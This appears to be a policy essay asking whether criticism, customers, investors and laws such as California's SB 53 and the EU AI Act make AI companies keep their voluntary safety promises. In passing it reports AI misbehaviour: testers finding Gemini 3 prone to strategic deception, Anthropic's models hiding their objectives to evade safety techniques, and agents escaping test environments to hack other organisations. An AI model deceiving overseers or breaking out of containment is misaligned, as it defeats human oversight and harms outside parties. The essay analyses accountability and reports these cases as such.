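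PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of its promise on testing, but alleges an explicit breach of its promise to explain how outsiders were involved. The second charge is stronger, because Google could have kept that promise by announcing that no government had tested the model, yet for five months it would not say whether any had. The testing charge is weaker because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results. Google could argue that a model card three weeks late still kept the promise, though safety information is most useful when people start using a model.

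Google handled its next major model, Gemini 3, differently. A detailed safety report was available on the day of the launch in November 2025, and The Stack linked to it in its launch coverage. Google's announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, named the same three firms and said the UK institute had received early access. Google also held back the model's Deep Think mode for more safety testing.

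Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes some unflattering findings from outside testers, such as a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances, but attributes them only to "third party evaluator(s)". Zvi Mowshowitz objected that if Google named the testers, they could at least confirm the basic facts when the model came out.

The letter may have contributed to these changes, since naming the testers met part of one demand. But Google had already started to publish more and had other reasons to change. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter. In July, the Future of Life Institute had also urged Google DeepMind to be more open about outside evaluations in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Google does not appear to have met the parliamentarians' other two demands.

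Whether a safety report counts as late still depends on the meaning of "deployment". On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and give only restricted access (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has separate sections on independent testing, is from October, so the first users seem to have had the model before the report came out. The report would not count as late under the parliamentarians' definition, because the public could not yet use the model.

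### xAI's late framework

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 covered only future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). The company said it planned to release an updated version within three months, which gave it until 10 May. The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed this deadline (Çelebi, 2025).

Criticism grew in July, when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* quotes some researchers at rival companies who also criticized xAI, calling its approach "completely irresponsible". The Future of Life Institute told xAI to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

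xAI (2025) dated its finished framework 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. Critics had asked for this document all summer, so they may have hurried it along. It is also possible that xAI took six months to write it and would have published it that week anyway. The company does not appear to have explained the delay.

The result disappointed at least one of the critics. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the honesty test xAI chose for its main limit had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI had not replied a week after the criticism first appeared.

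By then, xAI had also released the coding model that exceeded the limit. Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* the same week that California's governor signed a law requiring the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. xAI kept the limit in its December framework (xAI, 2025) but dropped it the following June. Critics had obtained a framework with a numerical limit, but they could not get the company to stick to it.

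### Two complaints about Anthropic's version 3.0

After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages. One was the threshold for automated research, where doubled progress could mean two things. The other did not make clear whether Anthropic could still pause development when the policy did not require it to.

Anthropic clarified both in version 3.1 on 2 April, 37 days after the original. It credited readers with noticing the problems and said that neither edit significantly changed the substance of the policy. The complaint therefore changed the policy's wording but not, at the time, what Anthropic did. The clearer wording was still useful, because outsiders can't judge whether a company has crossed a threshold if they don't know what the threshold measures.

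Anthropic also answered other critics, who objected to the removal of the pause commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described such changes as "moving the goalposts", Axios reported. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February without restoring the pause commitment.

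These two complaints are useful to compare because they concern the same company and document. Anthropic could fix an ambiguous sentence in an afternoon, whereas restoring the commitment might one day have delayed its progress by months.

### Eight criticisms and what followed

The table adds three disputes from earlier sections. Publishing something the company owed counts as a change in conduct. "None known" means no public evidence shows a change, though the company may have made one privately.

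| Criticism | Did the company answer? | What changed afterwards? | Was criticism the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (April 2025) | Partly | Conduct: a card 22 days after release and a fuller one after 34 | Possibly |
| Google: the parliamentarians' letter (August 2025) | Partly | Conduct: a same-day report and named testers for Gemini 3, within three months | Possibly, for the names |
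| xAI: missed framework deadline (May 2025) | No known answer | Conduct: a framework 102 days late | Possibly |
| xAI: coding model over the honesty limit (September 2025) | Partly | Wording: the limit disappeared ten months after the breach | No evidence |
| OpenAI: missing misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Yes | None known | – |
| Google: no published evaluation of the updated Deep Think (February 2026) | Partly | None known | – |
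| Anthropic: unclear passages in version 3.0 (early 2026) | Yes | Wording: both clarified after 37 days | Yes, by its own account |
| Anthropic: dropped pause commitment (2026) | Yes | None: not restored by December | – |

None of the critics can point to a documented loss of money, customers or staff that their criticism caused, so the third question of the test does not need a column.

Companies gave at least a partial answer in seven of the eight cases. In three, they also changed their conduct, each time mainly by publishing something. No company withdrew a model after one of these complaints. Google did delay Deep Think in November 2025, but three months later it updated the same mode without publishing a new evaluation.

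OpenAI blamed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex on ambiguous wording in its framework, which it could have clarified as easily as Anthropic clarified its own. But seven months later, in September 2026, the same version was still in force. OpenAI may already have been planning a larger rewrite. Or it may have left the wording alone because clarifying it would have meant choosing between a rule that its critics said it had broken and a visibly weaker one.

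### Does a reputation for safety make a company listen?

Anthropic presents itself as an unusually careful developer, and that reputation helps it recruit researchers and persuade governments. Google's reputation depends less on safety, but it is a household name that deals with regulators around the world. xAI has never relied much on a reputation for caution. If reputational pressure works as the theory predicts, Anthropic should be the most responsive to criticism and xAI the least.

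Their replies fit that order fairly well. Anthropic explained itself in both cases, Google gave partial answers, and xAI mostly kept quiet. xAI also stayed silent in a scandal unrelated to its framework. On 2 January 2026, days after Grok had generated sexualised images of children, Ars Technica reported in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) that it could find no official acknowledgement from the company.

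The link between a company's reputation and its response to criticism is weaker for conduct. xAI, which had the least reputation to lose, eventually published its overdue framework, while Anthropic did not restore its pause commitment. A good reputation can also protect a company from criticism, because people who trust it are more likely to accept its reasons. Anthropic still ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index after dropping the pause commitment, its best-known promise.

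Eight cases are too few to settle whether public criticism changes what companies do. The critics also asked the companies for different things, and Anthropic's quick response was to the easiest request in the table.

### Do precise promises attract the most criticism?

Some people worry that criticism punishes the wrong companies. A breach is easier to spot when a promise contains a number, so executives may learn to write vaguer promises.

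xAI's honesty limit did expose the company to an accusation of a breach, but only because it had also published the score. xAI's framework also required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, in its version on the forum LessWrong, noted that the company had not said whether the coding model met that standard. Nobody could accuse it of a breach there. Withholding a result protects a company from criticism just as well as a vague rule does.

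The parliamentarians wrote that they were particularly troubled that Google, which had helped to establish the standards, had abandoned them so early. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, told TIME that other companies' apparent violations also worried the group, but that it had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

General criticism falls more heavily on companies that promise little, as the failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in the 2026 index suggest. If a company dropped all its promises, critics could still accuse it of negligence, though no longer of hypocrisy.

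Little evidence supports the second half of the argument, that criticism makes companies write vaguer promises. xAI is the best example, since it removed the number whose breach had embarrassed it. But xAI gave no reason for the removal, and it had kept the number for months after the press reported the breach. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its pause commitment, and the commercial pressure that Holden Karnofsky described would have existed without outside scrutiny. In version 3.1, criticism made a promise more precise.

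Companies also benefit from making promises. The Midas Project complained in a February 2025 press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy, that companies were profiting from "the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. As long as announcing a promise helps a company's reputation more than breaking it later hurts, the company has reason to keep making promises. Legal risk may do more than criticism to discourage precise promises, now that California can hold large developers to what they publish.

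### When the critics are employees

Employees know more than other critics, and companies find them harder to ignore because skilled researchers can easily find work at a rival. They may go public after internal channels fail, or resign so that they can speak freely.

Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee within two weeks of the resignation, but the company dissolved the team and did not revive it.

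That same month, criticism clearly changed OpenAI's conduct on another matter. Vox revealed that departing staff had to sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements. Critics had a good chance of success because they had the documents, the company could fix the problem easily, and the people most offended were its own current and future staff. The dispute did not involve a safety promise, although the agreements could have stopped people from reporting broken ones.

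Employees acting together can force a company to reverse a decision, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when they threatened to leave over the dismissal of their chief executive, Sam Altman. But no comparable number of employees has threatened to resign over a safety commitment.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is not among the eight criticisms of broken or weakened promises because its signers asked the government for new measures. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of several rival companies supported the call, though this does not show that any of their companies slowed down. The letter may have made it easier for them to speak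 out, but OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave both executives and employees a reason to worry.

An employee risks less by signing a letter if a thousand colleagues sign it too. That makes mass letters easier to organise than resignations, but companies can also tolerate them more easily because the signatories keep working.

### The lapses nobody noticed

The eight criticisms are not a random sample, so they can't show how often criticism works. The true rate could be higher or lower than the rate among these eight. Each criticism became known because somebody remembered a promise, saw a lapse and had the time to publicise it. Campaign groups and specialist journalists did much of this work, and they mostly watch well-known American companies. The set leaves out any test a company quietly skipped and any fault it fixed after a private email.

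A fairer study would start from a list of model releases, record when each safety report appeared, and compare the releases that drew criticism with those that did not. In 2025, OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after the tool's February release, and Google took just as long to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps a company that launches a product before finishing its safety report needs about three weeks to complete it, with or without public criticism.

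Other companies published less. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one and also drew criticism. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

### How public criticism does on the three-part test

Public criticism often gets an answer, at least from companies that care what researchers and governments think of them, but many of the answers are partial. Google took five months to say when government testers had received its model, and did so only after a letter from parliamentarians. xAI sometimes did not reply.

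Criticism has changed conduct less often. It may have led companies to publish some overdue documents sooner and persuaded Google to name its testers, and it did lead Anthropic to fix two unclear passages. There is no good evidence that it has made a company withhold a model, add a costly safeguard or restore a dropped promise.

None of the eight criticisms led to a documented loss. OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements suggests that companies respond when they fear losing staff, but critics of broken safety promises have not yet made that threat credible.

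## Do customers and investors punish a broken promise?

Critics can usually only complain about a company, but its customers and investors can take their money elsewhere. If enough of them leave after Larkfield breaks a promise, it suffers financially whether or not it explains itself. They will only leave if they care about the promise, can see that Larkfield broke it, and have a better alternative.

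Even the first condition is hard to meet. Suppose Larkfield promises to test every six months whether its model can help people develop biological weapons, and then stops testing. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patient records still gets the same summaries. If the model later helps someone start an epidemic, the hospital will suffer, but so will hospitals that bought from a more careful company. Changing supplier would therefore cost the hospital money without making it noticeably safer.

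### Who could punish a company?

| | Do they care about the promise? | Can they see a breach? | Can they go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Probably less than about price, reliability and their own data | Mostly from public reports, unless a contract requires notice | Yes, but the rival may be no safer |
| Consumers | Some do | Mostly through the press | Easily |
| Investors | If a breach threatens their returns | Better than most people, when the company is selling shares | They can sell, but the company keeps what it raised |
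| Insurers | Yes, up to the limit of the policy | They can ask questions before offering cover | They can refuse cover or charge more |
| Government buyers | It depends on what the government wants | They can demand information as a condition of buying | Usually, and other buyers may follow them |

A customer who left Anthropic over its dropped pause commitment would have had trouble finding a safer supplier. Anthropic still had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and that was only a C+.

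Anthropic's sales show no sign of a mass departure of customers after it dropped the commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. That measure usually compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much. Some may still have left over the policy, because growth on that scale would hide their departure. The figures also don't show how many customers knew that the policy had changed.

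Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed this to a period when the company's models compared poorly with its rivals', and also mentioned unpopular releases and problems with data retention. None of these is a broken safety promise. This is one commentator's explanation, but it fits the idea that businesses respond to what they notice in their own work.

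Contracts could make breaches easier to see. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice when promised protections materially change, a right to have the problem fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. Under such a contract, Larkfield would have to tell the hospital that it had stopped testing, and the hospital could cancel without a penalty. Sharma's recommendation doesn't show that buyers ask for these terms or that AI companies agree to them.

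Insurers seem best placed to enforce a safety promise, since they lose money when something goes wrong and can question a company before they cover it. But their losses stop at the policy limit, so an insurer that covers Larkfield for up to $500 million would lose the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $500 billion one. Anthropic warns investors that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover the harm. Insurance may therefore encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents but do much less to prevent the disasters that frontier safety frameworks address.

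### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is the best available case for examining whether investors punish a broken promise, because a company has to describe its risks to prospective buyers. It filed its prospectus on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also discloses that its models have got better at evading some of its safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that this may make it harder to measure how safe they are.

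Anthropic revised what it told investors about its safety policy twice in about two weeks. The changes concern the threshold for automated research, and Zinner traces them through the filings:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
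- On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, and removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

Two days after the last filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Potential shareholders reading the share documents would have seen the news, but members of the public, to whom Anthropic had addressed its framework, could have missed it if they followed the safety policy only on the company's website.

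Investors still received little of the evidence. Anthropic did not tell them which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The disclosures also had a narrow purpose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for those people. The complaint is fair, but it is mainly about the purpose of a prospectus. An investor wants to know whether a disaster would ruin the company, and a disaster can be terrible for other people without ruining it.

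### What can a shareholder do?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors legal latitude to put safety ahead of profit, but gives outside shareholders little power to make them do so.

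According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares the company sells. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The founders control the vote on the other three. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

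Suppose an investor with 1% of the shares believes that Anthropic released a dangerous model too early. A shareholder proposal about the release would fail if the founders voted against it, and shareholders have had little time to organise one because trading began only on 19 November. The investor couldn't enforce the Trust's agreement with the company either. Sharma found that outside shareholders can do so only if they hold at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so such a stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars.

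Investors can always sell their shares, but Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that trades between investors do not change the amount Anthropic has already raised. Anthropic estimated that amount, including a private sale, at about $117 billion after costs. A lower share price would matter later, if Anthropic wanted to raise more money or attract staff with shares.

Shareholders would also struggle to find out who would stop a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring executives to defer to the board on such a decision. The safety policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer in most cases. Sharma asks how a disagreement among them, the board and the Trust would end, particularly if a delay meant missing a revenue target.

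OpenAI has a clearer rule, which lets the safety committee of the non-profit that controls it halt a release even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But that explicit authority comes from a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, so it is not an example of investors getting a company to accept stronger oversight.

### Did investors care about the safety promises?

Anthropic raised $65 billion three months after it dropped the pause commitment. In November, a week after disclosing that it had met its threshold for automated research, it expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day, it set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the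 total to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* treats a similar sequence, from the dropped promise to the higher valuation and the plan to go public, as a "receipt". The sequence shows that dropping the commitment didn't shut Anthropic out of the market, but not that investors rewarded the company for dropping it. They may have approved, disapproved but expected large profits anyway, or never thought about it. Nobody knows what they would have paid for an Anthropic that had kept its promise, and later changes in the share price can't show that either.

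Analysts' comments before the sale reveal more about investors' concerns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit with its mission could lead some investors to discount the stock. In other words, they might worry that the company would care too much about safety. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, gave Anthropic's governance a score that could rise or fall once the prospectus was out. It listed three open questions that bear on safety only indirectly: whether the founders would have control, whether the Trust would keep its status, and whether Anthropic had finished converting its corporate structure.

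Anthropic seems to have written for such readers. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. This is his interpretation, and the prospectus gives some evidence against it by listing human extinction among its risks. But if he is right, Anthropic expected a strong commitment to costly safety measures to put investors off.

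Some of the buyers also had a commercial reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly, because they sell to it and could lose sales if it slowed down. Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of shares, and Google, which sells it cloud computing, bought about $10 billion. By the autumn, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, so a long pause could leave it paying for machines that earned less than planned.

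Sharma thinks investors should worry about this for their own sake, because a company that can't afford to delay a launch may release something that later ruins it. Sharma suggests that before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should be asked to model a 90-day delay, including the continuing computing bills and the effect on executives' pay. This would be a good test of a pause commitment, because a promise to stop is worth little if stopping for three months would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic's shareholders have an immediate reason to ask for this analysis, since the company decided in late November to hold back new advanced models.

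### The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions

The American government was a customer with the power that the hospital lacked. It wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to national security.

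There is a reasonable argument for the government's side. Armed forces need to know that their tools will work, and in a democracy the law and elected officials decide what the military may do. A supplier that can add its own limits gains some influence over military operations without anyone having voted for it. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after supplying them was a security risk.

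Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for its views, in violation of the First Amendment. A company can normally choose what it sells and on what terms, and a buyer that dislikes the terms can go to a competitor. Calling an American company a security risk over a contract dispute goes well beyond switching to a competitor.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon made two designations under different laws. In August (on the 27th, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*), a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's security argument. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).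 The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That was the latest position reported by early December.

Anthropic had already lost government business over the dispute, and it expects the damage could spread. In the prospectus, it warns of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, go without its products or demand extra protection in their contracts. That protection would probably cover loss of access to Claude, and would not make the model safer.

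The restrictions at issue limit what a customer may do with a model. They are not part of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, which mainly governs how Anthropic assesses its models' risks and what it does about them. A customer might also never learn of a breach of the framework, such as a skipped safety test, whereas the Pentagon knew at once that Anthropic had refused its request.

The case is therefore poor evidence of how buyers would treat a broken framework, but better evidence that market pressure can work against safety as well as for it. A buyer can only enforce the promises it wants a company to keep. The Pentagon cared about the restrictions, could see them and was willing to use another supplier, and it used that power to punish Anthropic for refusing to drop them.

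One customer can't represent the whole market, and this one was a government, with powers that no bank or hospital has. Besides telling agencies to stop buying, as a customer might, it used its authority as a government to designate the company a security risk. If the California court was right about retaliation, part of the harm to the company was political punishment rather than a market response.

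### How market pressure does on the three-part test

Companies have given investors some answers. Anthropic told investors about its threshold for automated research and updated what it had told them within days. However, the law requires a company that sells shares to disclose its risks, so pressure from investors doesn't fully explain the disclosure. The disclosure also concerned a threshold that Anthropic had met, rather than a promise it had broken.

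Neither the share offering nor the Pentagon dispute shows buyers or investors making a company keep a safety promise. The Pentagon pushed Anthropic to give up its restrictions, and Anthropic went to court instead.

Keeping its restrictions hurt Anthropic in that dispute, but its customers and investors did not visibly punish it for dropping the pause commitment.

This conclusion would change if buyers with leverage started using it to promote safety. A large customer could write Larkfield's testing promise into its contract, require notice of any change and cancel if the tests stopped. An insurer could charge more to a company that failed a compliance review. Either action would leave a document giving the reason, such as a cancellation letter or a quote for the higher premium, which would be much better evidence than a change in the share price.

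## When can a court or regulator enforce a voluntary promise?

Customers can leave a company and critics can embarrass it, but neither can make it hand over its records. A court can, and it can also order the company to pay money or stop what it is doing. It needs a legal ground to do so, and a broken promise is not always one. If Larkfield states on its website that it tests every model for help with biological weapons, and then skips a test, it has broken no contract with its readers. Somebody who wanted to take it to court would have to use one of these routes:

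| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | A large developer broke a duty in the law, such as following its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state's attorney general | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
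| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The company broke the Act intentionally or negligently | Required changes, limits on sales, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Deceptive-practice law | Federal and state authorities, and sometimes private parties | The company misled people about something that mattered to them | Court orders, penalties, repayment |
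| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | The company misled investors about something important | Penalties, damages for investors |
| Negligence | Someone who suffered harm | A lack of reasonable care caused the harm | Damages |

### California's duty to follow a framework

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The main duties fall on large developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

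A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the dangers of using models internally.

Suppose Larkfield's framework requires a biological weapons test before each release, and Larkfield releases a model without one. The attorney general would have to show that Larkfield is a large developer, that its framework required the test and that Larkfield didn't run it. The attorney general wouldn't have to show that anyone was hurt. The penalty would depend on how serious the violation was. If the attorney general chose not to sue, no customer, rival or campaign group could bring the case under SB 53.

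The law also requires a company to publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. Deploying a model means making it available to anyone outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google's excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the release was "experimental", would be weak today because all of Google's free users could try the model.

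Companies may redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction. They must keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could read it later. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general has to rely partly on employees to find out about a breach. Staff who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

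### The company still writes the rules

SB 53 makes a company follow its framework but mostly lets the company decide what the framework requires. For instance, Larkfield has to describe its thresholds, but no official decides whether they are too high.

Larkfield can also change its promises. Releasing a model that exceeds the framework's limit on help with biological attacks would break the framework and therefore the law. But if Larkfield first raises the limit from two successes in 100 attempts to six, it can legally release a model that succeeds in five. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", but by then customers may have been using the model for weeks. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, although a false statement in it could bring a separate penalty.

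Zhu points out that readers need a list of what changed in a framework as well as a justification for the change. Larkfield could write two honest paragraphs about its new limit and leave out nine other edits. The law also doesn't define "material modification".

Even under the existing duty, xAI may have broken the law if it uses its published framework to comply with SB 53 and did not justify removing its honesty limit anywhere else. California has not publicly accused xAI of a violation.

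### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic supported SB 53. To comply with the law, it published a document called the Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The Midas Project objected to this arrangement. Gallagher, writing for the group, describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the scaling policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this account, only Anthropic's vague promises are legally binding. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because it is easy to comply with.

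Anthropic does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. When it published the compliance framework in December 2025, it described the scaling policy as a voluntary document that sets out what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. This is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, because a company that faces a fine for missing an ambitious target may stop setting such targets, and a separate policy could preserve them. But it doesn't explain why the binding document contains so few firm safeguards. The separation also didn't preserve Anthropic's most ambitious promise, its pause commitment, which the company dropped two months after publishing the framework.

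The compliance framework has also changed. Zhu found a changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site where it hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

Anthropic's scaling policy may have some legal force under SB 53. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the scaling policy seems to fit that definition too. But a court might accept that Anthropic must follow only the document it chose for compliance. The law's ban on misleading statements is a firmer basis for a case, because it covers anything a developer states about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic claimed in the scaling policy to have a safeguard that it did not have, California could sue. Anthropic would have a defence if it made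 the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable at the time.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. A company that operates in both states will probably write one framework for both, so New York's law may expand the penalties more than it expands what companies commit to.

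Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the main duties come from the Act itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). That threshold is a tenth of California's. The Commission can also designate other models. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

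Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing the code of practice and maintaining a safety framework under it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission therefore doesn't have to accept a weak framework just because a company has followed it, which is an important advantage over SB 53.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider that refuses to cooperate or gives false information. The provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

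The first investigations may be close. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers argued the Act does not apply to such testing because it exempts research. The exemption covers work on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A test that was meant to stay inside a closed environment but reached another organisation's servers does not fit neatly into either category.

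### Older laws that a broken promise can trigger

**Deception.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce their own versions. They generally have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable people and that it mattered to their decisions. If Larkfield states that it tests every model when it doesn't, the claim is false. A promise to test every model in the future is harder to challenge, because a company can make it sincerely and later change its mind. Anthropic announced at length that it was dropping its pause commitment, so the change itself would make a poor deception case. This law mainly punishes a company for leaving a promise in place while doing something else.

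**Securities disclosure.** An investor who sues over a false statement usually has to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless. Claims over the registration documents for newly offered shares are easier because the investor does not have to prove intent. Courts have found that a company can mislead investors by warning that something *might* happen when it already has. Anthropic probably reduced this risk when it corrected its warning about unnoticed acceleration before its share sale. But securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If Larkfield secretly skipped a test and its share price never fell, investors would have little to recover, even if the model was very dangerous.

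To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby harmed them. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal weight here, because American courts ask what practice was reasonable. Following common practice is not enough, however. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner should have provided a working radio receiver, even though many owners did not, since a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one.

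In a negligence case, a published framework can help the person suing by showing that the company knew of a danger and thought a particular safeguard was practical. The framework doesn't settle the case, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. A company that fully followed a weak framework can still lose, because the court decides what was reasonable. Negligence is therefore one of the few legal claims where a company gains little by writing a weak framework.

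Its weakness is that somebody must be hurt first and must then prove the cause. If a terrorist used Larkfield's model along with textbooks and advice from a friend, it would be hard to show that the model made the difference. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the company owns. Congress dealt with that problem for nuclear accidents in 1957 by combining insurance with a cap on what the industry pays. Kierans and colleagues note, however, that a cap on liability doesn't reduce the potential damage.

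Families and users have already brought claims of this kind over ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Tech Justice Law Project combines negligence, product liability and unfair competition claims on behalf of the parents of the late Adam Raine. Its later *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman overruled the safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. It uses a departing researcher's public criticism of OpenAI's safety culture as evidence that the company knew of the danger. These are allegations about harm to individual users, but they show how a lawyer can use a company's record on safety against it.

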